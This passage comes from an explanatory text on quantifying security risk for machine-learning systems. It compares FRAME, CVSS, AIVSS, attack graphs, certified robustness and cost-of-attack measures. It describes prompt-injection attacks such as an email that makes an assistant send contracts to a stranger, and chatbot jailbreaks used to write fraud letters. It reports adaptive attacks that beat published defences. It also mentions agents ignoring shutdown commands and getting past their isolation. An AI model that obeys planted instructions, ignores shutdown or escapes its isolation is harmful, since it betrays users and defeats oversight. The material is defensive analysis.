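To update a score after retraining, Shapira and colleagues multiply it by the attack's success rate against retrained models. They use a rate of 30%, so 5.984 becomes 1.795. However, the original score already includes a success rate, the one for models without this defence. The new rate should replace the old one:

S′ = S × (SR after retraining / SR before)

The published method can lower an attack's risk score even when the defence has no effect. If an attack succeeds 75% of the time both before and after retraining, its risk hasn't changed, but the update lowers its score from 5.984 to 4.488.

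The original success rate isn't given, but a score of 5.984 requires it to be at least 59.8%, since neither N nor I can exceed 1. This assumes that an online review has no physical version of the attack. The corrected score after retraining therefore lies between 1.8 and 3.0. Among the attacks that retraining doesn't affect, the highest score is 2.849. So the owner can't tell whether evasion has dropped to fourth place, as the published table shows, or is still the shop's biggest risk.

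### Success rates from the literature

Researchers are more likely to write up an attack that works, and journals are more likely to accept it. Suppose ten teams try the same attack on ten similar models, with success rates of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The average is 41%. If only the four most successful teams publish, the average in the published papers will be 75%.

A published success rate can also be too low, because a skilled attacker who adapts the method to a particular product may do much better than the published attempts, as CAISI's staff did in their agent-hijacking tests. An assessor can't correct for both effects without knowing which is larger for the system at hand. Published rates also differ in how they count attempts and successes, and averaging them doesn't remove those differences.

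The evidence is also limited for some attacks. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications in Shapira and colleagues' collection, and availability attacks for only 4% of the records, so the scores for slowing down the review model probably rest on few close matches. Shapira and colleagues checked the extraction by comparing 50 random records with the papers by hand, and found an average accuracy of 0.8. An error in a record directly changes a risk score only if it affects the success rate, rather than a minor detail of the system.

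Even with perfect success rates, FRAME's likelihood would capture only half of NIST's definition, because none of its 33 questions covers how often anyone attacks. The score is closer to the likelihood that a given attack will work if a given attacker tries it. The questions also don't cover how many attempts the attacker can make. The experts who reviewed FRAME recommended adding a question on this, because monitoring may expose an attack that needs many queries.

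### What agreement can establish

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on the review model, the malware filter, the photograph ranker, a system that steers mobile-network traffic, one that aims satellite beams and one that judges how relevant products are to a search. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questionnaire, then reviewed the top-ranked attacks. For all six systems, they agreed that these attacks were the most serious.

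This agreement is weak evidence because the scores were calculated partly from the owners' severity answers. An owner who rates integrity failures as very severe will probably agree with a list that puts them at the top, whether or not the rest of the calculation is any good.

Three specialists in adversarial machine learning also discussed each result and gave it a joint rating, which averaged 9 out of 10 across the six systems. They rated the accuracy of the scores for individual attacks at 9.2 on average, and the relevance of those attacks at 8.9. Their opinion carries more weight than the owners' because they knew the subject and hadn't filled in the questionnaire. But they had seen the list before rating it, and people tend to agree with a list that looks sensible. They might have rated a simpler list that always put evasion first nearly as highly. A more demanding test would have the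 experts rank the attacks on their own, then compare their ranking with FRAME's and with that of a simple alternative.

Neither group's agreement shows that attackers will behave as the ranking implies. To test that, someone would have to score many systems, wait a few years, and check whether the high-scoring attacks happened more often or did more damage. Experts can also overlook the same threat. For instance, FRAME's questionnaire allows "LLM" as a type of model, but its table of attacks has no entry for prompt injection, so it can't rank the most obvious threat to the email assistant.

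### The standard score for software flaws

Most security teams already score flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. Scores in version 3.1, published in 2019, can be calculated by hand. Suppose a stranger's email makes the assistant send him contracts from the office worker's mailbox.

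| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can he attack? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Does success depend on conditions he can't control? | No | 0.77 |
| Does he need an account? | No | 0.85 |
| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| How much confidentiality is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| How much integrity is lost? | None | 0 |
| How much availability is lost? | None | 0 |

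The formula adds a term for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a term for impact:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)(1 − 0)] = 3.60

CVSS rounds the total up to 7.5, which counts as "high". This assumes that the damage stays within the vulnerable component, which is also a question in the standard. The expression in square brackets has the form that appears to be missing from Shapira and colleagues' impact formula.

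Two trained people can often agree on the answers for a typical software flaw, but several answers are debatable for the planted email. The worker has to ask for a summary before the assistant reads the message. If that counts as another person doing something, 0.85 becomes 0.62 and the score falls to 6.5. The question about conditions outside the attacker's control is even harder to answer. CVSS rates an attack as easy only if it can be expected to succeed repeatedly, and a planted email may work once in 500 tries. Rating it as hard changes 0.77 to 0.44 and gives a score of 5.9. CVSS has no rating in between, so an attack that works 80% of the time might score 7.5 and one that works 0.2% of the time would score 5.9, a small difference for a 400-fold gap in success rate.

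Jailbreaks are harder to score with CVSS. Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to write fraud letters. The chatbot leaks no data, still serves everyone else, and arguably has lost no integrity. If a scorer rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity, and availability as "none", the CVSS score is 0. A scorer who treats the broken restriction as a low loss of integrity gets 5.3, and one who treats it as a high loss gets 7.5. None of these scores includes the harm to the fraud victims, because CVSS covers only harm to the system and its data.

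CVSS is also designed for separate flaws that a supplier can name and fix, and it gives each one a base score that applies wherever people run the software. A language model's tendency to follow planted instructions is not a flaw of that kind, and the harm depends on the application around the model. For example, the model's developer can't rate the effect on confidentiality without knowing whether a customer will connect the model to a mailbox or a recipe collection. Each organisation can use further CVSS metrics to adjust the base score for its own circumstances, but here those adjustments would determine nearly all of the final score.

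FIRST's guidance also states that CVSS measures severity, not risk, which many users overlook. Even a correct score of 7.5 would not measure how many people will send such emails. Version 4.0, published in 2023, has more questions and replaces the formula with a table of scores based on experts' comparisons, but it still has no input for a measured success rate.

### Weighing attacks by expert comparison

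In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) adapted the approach to attacks on machine learning. Their questions cover the attacker's access and knowledge, and the attack's impact, complexity and performance. They asked eight experts to compare these attributes in pairs. For example, the experts judged whether an attacker would find it harder to get data similar to the training set or to tamper with a sensor's view, and how much harder.

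Comparing pairs can reveal inconsistent answers. An expert who says that A is three times as hard as B, and B twice as hard as C, should say that A is about six times as hard as C. When an expert's answers were too inconsistent, Bitton and colleagues asked the expert to revise them. They then measured agreement between the experts on a scale from 0 to 1 and found 0.75, which they call strong.

The experts gave the most weight to what the attacker needs, and less to impact and success rate. The highest-scoring attacks were therefore those that need very little, such as evasion that relies only on the model's decisions, or copying a model through queries. Poisoning scored fairly low despite its impact, because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

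That is a reasonable average over many systems but a poor guide to the review ranker, since any shopper with an account can write to its training data. The name "severity" is also misleading, because the score depends heavily on how easy the attack is. An assessor who multiplied the score by her own estimate of likelihood would count the attack's difficulty twice, much as the retraining update counts the success rate twice.

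### Scoring agents

OWASP's AIVSS project extends CVSS to agents. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) presented the latest draft of the scoring system in March 2026. The system starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adjusts it using ten "risk amplification factors", a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. The underlying idea, which OWASP describes as a force multiplier, is that the same flaw can do more damage in a system that pursues goals over time, remembers earlier sessions and operates tools.

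A simplified calculation for the email assistant illustrates such an adjustment. It starts from the CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5 and uses an invented rule with three features instead of OWASP's equation and ten factors. Each feature counts 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present, and the total determines how far the score moves from 7.5 towards 10.

| Feature | Assistant that sends mail by itself | Assistant that saves drafts |
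|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval | 1 | 0 |
| Operates tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Remembers earlier sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the maximum | 2.5/3 | 1/3 |
| Score | 9.6 | 8.3 |

The assistant that can send mail should score higher than the draft-only one, because it does more harm if hijacked. But the 1.3-point difference depends on arbitrary choices, such as treating partial memory as half as dangerous as full memory, which nobody measured. The adjustment also starts from a baseline that assumes the contracts leave the mailbox, which the draft-only assistant can't cause on its own, so an assessor would have to score the baseline separately for each version.

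Version 0.8 includes a statistical caveat about ordinal and *interval* scales. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees, equal steps represent equal differences, so it makes sense to add and average values. Ratings such as "none", "partial" and "full" are ordinal, meaning they only have an order. Suppose one agent has a single feature fully and another has two features partly. If "full" counts as 1 and "partial" as 0.5, they tie at 1. If "partial" counts as 0.4, the first agent looks riskier, by 1 to 0.8. If it counts as 0.6, the second looks riskier, by 1.2 to 1. All three values preserve the order of the ratings, so the ratings alone don't determine which agent should rank higher.

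The same objection applies to FRAME's answers and to the values in CVSS, but some rankings are still useful. If one agent's rating is at least as high as another's on every factor, and higher on one, any sensible choice of numbers will rank it higher. For less clear cases, an assessor can recalculate the scores with several different spacings between the numbers and rely only on the parts of the ranking that stay the same.

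The scoring system is accompanied by OWASP's list of ten core risks for agents. Experts ordered the list by severity, with tool misuse first, access-control violations second and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. The planted email fits all three categories, just as it fit three headings in OWASP's list for language models. OWASP acknowledges that the categories overlap and repeats some material on purpose. An assessor who rated the email by using a matching category's general rating could therefore choose one from either the top or the bottom of the list.

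Tool misuse also includes accidents. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a trading agent misreads a prompt, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to shut down, with no attacker involved. Accidents and attacks can share a severity score, but they need separate estimates of likelihood.

### Attack graphs

All these scores rate attacks one at a time, but real intruders combine attacks. An *attack graph* represents these combinations. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, an open-source program that uses vulnerability databases and network scans to build such graphs for company networks.

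The program works with facts and rules. A fact might be that a server runs software with a known flaw. One standard rule is that an attacker can run code on a machine if he can reach it over the network and it offers a service with a flaw that he can exploit remotely. When a rule's conditions hold, its conclusion becomes a new fact that other rules can use. The program continues until it has found every route to the attacker's goal.

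Existing versions of MulVAL could establish that an intruder was able to alter a file, but not that the file held the training data of a model, so tampering with it would change that model's decisions. Bitton and colleagues added facts for the parts of a machine-learning system, including datasets, training programs, stored models and the monitoring jobs that trigger retraining. With rules of this kind, the graph for the review ranker could contain two routes to the same result:

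- An intruder steals an analyst's password, uses her laptop to reach the review database, and changes the training labels.
- A review agency uses its own accounts to vote for its fake reviews, which also changes the labels.

Both routes then pass through the weekly retraining run. The shop could block the first with better passwords, but a check on the data just before retraining would hinder both. A list of separate scores doesn't show which attacks share a step. The graph can also show that a flaw with a modest CVSS score matters a great deal, if it is on the only machine that can write to the training data.

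The graph includes only attacks that its rules cover, and Bitton and colleagues note that people must keep updating a tool like MulVAL as new attacks appear. The rules also describe what is possible without giving probabilities, which works better for a stolen password than for an email attack that succeeds once in 500 tries.

An assessor who combines the probabilities of several attack routes has to account for the steps they share. Suppose each of two routes has a 40% chance of reaching the data check, and the check misses half of all tampering. If she treats the routes as independent, each succeeds 20% of the time, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. But if the check has a blind spot that makes it either miss both kinds of tampering or catch both, the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²), or 32%. The error is small here, but with ten routes, treating them as independent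 gives 89%, when the chance can't exceed 50%.

### Ranking or expected loss

Each of these methods supports some decisions and not others.

| Method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| FRAME score | A first ordering of known attacks on one system, by one attacker | Comparison between systems, or a probability |
| CVSS score | Deciding which ordinary software flaws to examine first | The success rate of an attack on a model, or its frequency |
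| Bitton and colleagues' severity score | A general ordering of attack techniques by what they demand | The risk to a system with unusual access, such as public voting |
| AIVSS score | A comparison of agents whose ratings differ clearly | Fine distinctions that depend on how the ratings convert to numbers |
| Attack graph | Finding routes to a goal and the steps they share | The chance that anyone takes a route, without further data |
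| Expected loss | Comparing a risk with the cost of a defence | A precise figure, when the number of attacks is a guess |

OWASP expects its scores to inform decisions to continue using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it. A firm can reasonably use a score to trigger a closer look, for example by requiring a person to review anything above 7. The score is a weak basis for the final decision, because an 8 is not twice as bad as a 4, and the scores of several lesser risks cannot be added together to match that of a more serious one.

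Decisions about spending require risks to be expressed in money. Suppose the email assistant's maker could require approval for every outgoing message, which would cost £30,000 a year in customers' time and prevent nine out of ten thefts. Each theft costs £50,000, and a hostile email succeeds 0.2% of the time. If the maker's customers receive 1,000 hostile emails a year, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.002 × £50,000, or £100,000, and the approval step prevents £90,000 of it. Nobody has counted the hostile emails, so the figure of 1,000 is uncertain. But the maker can calculate that the approval step breaks even at about 333 hostile emails a year across all customers, and judging whether the true number is above or below 333 is much easier than estimating the number itself.

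## Why risk from an attacker is hard to quantify before deployment

The break-even figure of 333 hostile emails a year assumes that 0.2% of them succeed. If 20% succeed, four a year are enough to justify the approval step. CAISI's staff produced a jump of that kind by writing new attacks, which raised the hijacking rate from 11% to 81%.

The reasons for distrusting a rate measured before release form an argument with four premises:

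1. Testers try only the attacks they have thought of.
2. Attackers choose their attacks after the defence is in place, and change them when they fail.
3. Nobody can list all the harmful inputs, or write a rule that picks out exactly those.
4. The system and the tools connected to it change after release.

If these are true, the measured rate is a floor for how well the best attack works, and not an estimate of it.

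### A floor without a ceiling

Let p(a) be the true chance that attack a succeeds. If the testers try a set of attacks T, and the attacker can choose from a larger set A that includes T, then

max over a in T of p(a) ≤ max over a in A of p(a)

Suppose the testers write 40 hostile emails for the assistant and the best one works 3% of the time. The best email an attacker could write works at least 3% of the time, and the test doesn't rule out a rate of 90%. Testers can't calculate a margin of error for the attacks they left out, as a pollster can for the voters she didn't question, because they don't pick attacks at random from everything an attacker might do.

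Chance can make the floor on an attacker's success rate look higher than it is. If each of the 40 emails works 1% of the time and the testers send each one 50 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds twice or more, for a measured rate of at least 4%. The testers should retest their best email in new trials before relying on its rate.

The lower bound also applies only to an attacker with the testers' skill and access. Most real attackers may succeed less often, so 3% could be far too high for the average hostile email, though it could also be far too low for the most dangerous one.

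### Attackers who adapt

The best evidence that adaptation matters comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four methods to find attacks. The first kept the most promising attacks and had a language model rewrite them, up to 800 times per scenario. The second trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks. The third computed gradients, as attackers do with images. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

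The table compares a standard attack, which uses the same text every time, with the rewriting program. The target was an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the case of MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Standard attack | Rewriting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% |
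| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 2% (its developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 0% | 71% |
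| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

The remaining four defenses did no better. The trained attacker beat RPO, which adds a protective prompt, 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist jailbreaks, 100% of the time. It also beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every test.

MELON runs the agent twice, once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have caused it. On Meta's Llama 3.3 model, the rewriting program succeeded 76% of the time by observing what failed, without knowing how MELON worked, and 95% of the time once the team gave it a description of the defence. Keeping a defence secret therefore helped a little, but the competitors beat every challenge without knowing that any defence was in place.

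Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers advantages that a criminal may lack, including the detectors' confidence scores and plenty of computing power. Some success rates were also lower on a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, where the rewriting program succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against PIGuard. But when GPT-5 Mini had no defence, the standard attack succeeded 0% of the time and the rewriting program 75%. An assessor who had tried only the standard attack could have concluded that the model needed no protection.

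In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted, and got past seven of them, one only partly. Those seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, if a filter rounds every pixel before the classifier scores a picture, a tiny change to a pixel leaves the score exactly the same, so the gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. Pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and the attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the filter didn't round.

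In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took 13 defences from leading conferences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and got past all 13. No single strategy would have beaten all of them. Inventors tend to test a defence with the attacks they had in mind when they built it, which is a good reason to have someone else attack it.

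This record probably overrepresents weak defences, because researchers tend to examine the ones they expect to break. Adversarial training has held up for years. The stronger attack on the second-ranked CIFAR-10 model, for example, lowered its robust accuracy by only about two points. A measured rate is a lower bound, but it is probably close to the real value when the permitted changes are precisely defined and many people have worked on the attack. Attacks on text are still far from meeting these conditions.

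### Inputs that nobody can list

An assessor can't test every harmful input before deployment, so the risk depends partly on what attackers think of next. One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible emails of 1,000 tokens.

A rule could cover many emails at once, but whether an email is harmful often depends on more than its text. "Please send the signed contract to Mr Okafor" is an ordinary request when it comes from the office worker's manager but an attack when it comes from a stranger. Even a complete, fully visible sentence can have several meanings. The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a request to explain how people break banks' encryption, which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

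Vassilev, a NIST scientist and first author of its taxonomy of attacks, claims a proof that NIST described in June 2026 as showing that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the final article in May 2026.

The preprint treats guardrails as a *checker*, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts the statement only if the proof is valid. Vassilev assumes that prompts can be of any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that all decisions are computations. He argues that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a new one by adding a harmless opening to an existing one. His main theorem is that for every checker, there is a true statement that it will not accept, whatever the proof.

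The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

There are finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts that none of them output. Suppose n is a million and the checker could confirm that some forbidden prompt is one of these. Someone could then write a program that searches the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program would need about 20 bits for the number n and, say, 10,000 bits for fixed instructions. This 10,020-bit program would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker never confirms, for any prompt, that no program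 of a million bits or fewer outputs it.

This theorem does not imply that every set of guardrails has a bypass. It shows that the checker can't confirm the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not that it can't confirm whether x is harmful, and a guardrail can block x without any information about short programs. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a finite rule with no bypass, even though the theorem is true of it. The same goes for a help desk that answers only ten approved questions. To show that every *useful* set of guardrails has a bypass, the proof would need a premise about how many harmless prompts the guardrails must let through, and it has none.

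A second difficulty is that the search program has to go through the forbidden prompts, so it must contain a procedure for recognising them. Anyone with such a procedure would already have a perfect guardrail.

Vassilev extends the result to real systems, which limit prompt length. But a length limit makes the number of prompts finite, so a table of all the forbidden ones would be a perfect guardrail. He is right that nobody could compile or test such a table, though that is a practical obstacle and not a limit on what can be proved.

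The premise that nobody can list the harmful inputs doesn't depend on this proof, and for agents that write programs there is a stronger one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from a program's code whether it will ever do something forbidden, such as opening a safe. One of his programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program has not opened the safe in any test of up to a million steps, and mathematicians have believed since the 18th century that no such number exists. But nobody has proved it, so no gatekeeper can currently certify that the program will never open the safe.

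His general theorem rests on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. A gatekeeper who watches programs run will eventually catch each one that opens the safe. But no set of rules whose verdicts a machine can check will approve every program that never opens the safe and reject every program that does.

In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty rarely arises by chance, but an adversary can create it on purpose. He writes that a gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. It can then turn away the doubtful cases in between, though this means refusing some safe programs.

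### Whether a bypass exists, and whether anyone can find it

An assessor can't use a proof that a bypass exists to estimate how likely an attacker is to find one. If the only email that could hijack the assistant were one particular string of 900 meaningless tokens, a bypass would exist, but attackers would almost certainly never find it. Vassilev makes the same distinction when he notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a bypass, so defenders can still make bypasses harder to find.

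*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there can be a model for which harmful prompts are easy to write and no fast filter can tell them from innocent ones. The method hides the harmful request inside a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes little work to make but a long computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, because it has to run much faster than the model.

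The result assumes that such puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe. It also assumes a model built to solve them, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. Like the proof about undetectable backdoors described earlier, this one rules out a general guarantee but does not show that any product on sale has the problem. For actual products, the evidence that bypasses need few resources comes from experiments like those of Nasr and colleagues.

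### A system that keeps changing

However good the test is, the attack success rate it measures is a lower bound only for the version tested. The review shop retrains its ranker every week, so a rate measured in March applies to weights the shop no longer uses by April. The email assistant's maker may switch to a newer model, which could be easier or harder to fool.

Risk can grow faster than the number of tools an assistant has, because an attack may need two of them. Stealing contracts from old mail, for example, takes one tool that reads the mail and another that sends something out. Five tools form 10 pairs, and ten tools form 45. A developer who tests each new tool by itself could approve a calendar that shares its entries with outsiders without noticing that the assistant can now copy a contract into a shared appointment.

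Defences also change after deployment. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and update their guardrails as they find them. This is sensible, but it means the guardrails in use will soon differ from any measured before release.

### Ordinary software has no proof either

Companies assess and release web browsers and payroll programs that nobody has proved secure. As with machine-learning systems, testers try only what they think of, and intruders adapt. Pérez-Acle's theorem applies to programs in general, so the impossibility of listing every harmful input is not specific to machine learning.

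This objection weakens the third premise as a reason for treating learned systems as a special case. The conclusion still stands, because a clean security test of a payroll program doesn't measure the best intruder's chances of success either. But the lack of a reliable number isn't enough reason to forbid release, because by that standard companies could release hardly any software.

The remaining difference is one of degree. According to Vassilev in NIST's announcement, finding and using an unknown flaw in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state, while attackers can target language models using ordinary language. Many ordinary programs also have flaws that are easy to find and use, so his comparison fits well-maintained software best. Learned systems are also harder to repair, as the ranker's bias toward birthday reviews showed.

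### Risks that a proof can bound

Some narrow risks do have an upper bound. The differential-privacy bound described earlier covers every membership inference attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) provides an equivalent for changes to images, showing how to turn a classifier into one whose answer no small change can alter.

To apply this to the shop's advertisement filter, the software makes many copies of each picture and adds random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The filter classifies all the copies, and the most common answer wins. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the noisy copies of her version are mostly ones that the original could also have produced, so a clear majority can't flip. Let p_A be the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B the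 highest chance for any other answer. Then no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. The size of a change is its *ℓ2 distance*: square the change to each colour value, add the squares and take the square root.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the filter marks 925 of 1,000 noisy copies as advertisements. Allowing for chance, the shop can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least about 0.9. With only two possible answers, p_B is then at most 0.1, and

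R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

An attack is guaranteed to fail if it changes the picture by a distance of no more than 0.64. An attacker who spreads that change evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a small picture can move each value by 0.64/√3072, or about 0.012, which is nearly three of the 255 steps in the colour range. The usual benchmark allows eight steps per value, a distance of 1.74, which is well outside the guarantee. Turning a single pixel from black to white is also well outside it, at a distance of √3, or 1.73.

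More computing helps up to a point. If all 1,000 copies agreed, R would reach only about 1.23, because 1,000 votes aren't enough to establish that p_A is closer to 1. With 100,000 unanimous copies, R would be about 1.9, but the filter would have to run 100,000 times for one picture. Raising σ also increases R, but noisier copies are harder to classify correctly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, would move each colour value by a third of one step.

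This proof covers only an attacker who makes changes of limited ℓ2 distance to a picture somebody else has chosen. It does not cover cropping an advertisement or composing a new one. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise that protect against differently shaped sets of changes, but each guarantee covers only its own set. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that the certified radii are typically smaller than the size of changes people can't see.

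The guarantee also holds when the answer is wrong. An attacker can therefore look for a picture that the filter wrongly allows by a large majority, so that every picture near it is also wrongly allowed. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of attacks on smoothed classifiers by the radius within which the wrong answer is guaranteed.

The first two premises don't apply within a certificate's radius, since the certificate covers attacks that the testers never thought of and attackers who know the defence. It avoids the third by replacing "harmful inputs", which nobody can define, with inputs within a measurable distance of a given picture. The email assistant has no useful equivalent, because a stranger writes the whole email from scratch, and adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change that reverses its meaning.

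### Measuring the cost of an attack

If every useful system has some bypass, an assessor can ask how much work it takes to find one. Vassilev aims for a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Nasr and colleagues report some of the figures an assessor would need, although they wanted to learn whether defences could be beaten, not how much work that took. Their query counts are medians for only the scenarios in which the rewriting program succeeded within 800 queries.

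| Defence | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries | Success on GPT-5 Mini | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

Changing the model made more difference here than adding most of the defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker needed one more query with Spotlighting and 33 more with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few customers would accept.

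The medians understate the number of queries an attacker needs because they leave out failed attacks. On GPT-5 Mini with PIGuard, the program failed in 51% of scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is more than 800 queries, compared with 82 for the successful attacks alone. An assessor should ask for a median that includes the failures.

A hundred queries is still very few, and an attacker can reuse any attack she finds. Suppose it costs her £500 to find an email that hijacks 2% of the assistants that read it, and each hijacking earns her £20. Sending it to 10,000 people brings in £4,000. If a better defence raises her cost to £5,000, she profits only if she can send the email to more than 12,500 people. The maker therefore has to compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's total gain, which grows with the number of customers using the same model.

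This approach weakens the third premise, because undiscovered harmful inputs matter less if finding them costs more than they are worth. It also accounts for adaptation, provided that the people measuring the cost are allowed to adapt. But the first premise still applies. A tester who succeeds after 13 queries has shown that an attack is possible in 13 or fewer, but one who fails after 800 has not shown that an attack needs more than 800, since somebody with a better idea might need five. In 29 scenarios that both the program and the competitors attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one competitor succeeded in every one.

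### Assuming that the model is fooled

The assessor can also assume that a hostile email will fool the model, instead of estimating the chance, and work out how much damage the surrounding software would allow. For the email assistant, this depends on its permissions.

| What the software permits | Worst result of one hostile email |
|---|---|
| Searching all old mail and sending to anyone | The stranger receives the worker's contracts |
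| Searching all old mail and sending only to colleagues | Contracts reach the wrong people in the firm, and outsiders too if a colleague's assistant forwards them |
| Sending to anyone, but no searching while a stranger's email is in the text | False messages go out in the worker's name, and other mail from the same batch may leak |
| Saving drafts only | The worker believes a false summary or approves a bad draft |

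None of these rows depends on how clever the email is, but some limits are weaker than they look. The maximum loss depends as much on how quickly the firm detects a theft as on the limit per request. Suppose the mailbox holds 400 contracts, each leak costs the firm £2,000, and the software lets the assistant open at most five old messages per request. One hijacked request can then cost the firm at most £10,000. But if the worker makes 20 requests a day, a persistent attacker could hijack them all and take 100 contracts a day. A firm that checks its logs weekly would lose all 400, or £800,000, before anyone noticed. With a daily check, it would lose at most 100, or £200,000.

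A stricter design separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. The software lists the actions needed for the worker's request before the model reads any outside text. If she asks for a summary of the morning's email, the list is to open the new messages, summarise them and display the result. A hostile email can spoil the summary, but it can't add "search" or "send" to the list. Nasr and colleagues left such designs, including CaMeL, out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. They also warn that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. If the worker asks the assistant to do whatever each email requires, the software can't list the actions in advance.

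Once the damage is capped, the first three premises matter much less, because the assessor no longer needs to know which attacks exist or how often they work. The fourth matters more because each new tool or permission can raise the cap, so the maker has to reassess the worst case before enabling it. The software that enforces the limits can also have flaws, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got past the isolation around them.

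Limiting a model's permissions does little against jailbreaks. When a criminal persuades a chatbot to write fraud letters, the harm comes from the text itself, which the chatbot can produce without any tools. The developer could assume that every refusal will fail, but the severity estimate would then have to cover everything the model knows how to write.

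## Deciding whether a system is secure enough to release

Every safeguard on the email assistant leaves some risk behind. Before release, somebody has to accept or refuse this *residual risk*. The amount that person is prepared to accept is their *risk tolerance*.

Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend a level of risk tolerance because it is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". If a hostile web page hijacks a recipe assistant 2% of the time, someone gets a bad recipe. The same rate in an email assistant can lose a firm its contracts, so no single number suits both. Vassilev and colleagues also don't say how an organisation should decide. They think testing before release can prevent many attacks but can't rule out the rest, so organisations may need other measures for high-stakes uses.

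The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

The person who accepts the risk is often not the one who would be harmed. If the assistant leaks a contract, the leak also harms the firm's client, who never agreed to the risk. Setting the risk tolerance before seeing any test results helps, because a team that has spent a year on a product will be tempted to accept whatever number it gets.

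### A complete assessment of the email assistant

The numbers in this assessment are illustrative, except those credited to published tests. The maker plans to sell the assistant to firms with a total of 1,000 office workers. The maker's insurance covers £2 million, so its directors decide in advance that a single day's attack must not cost customers more than that.

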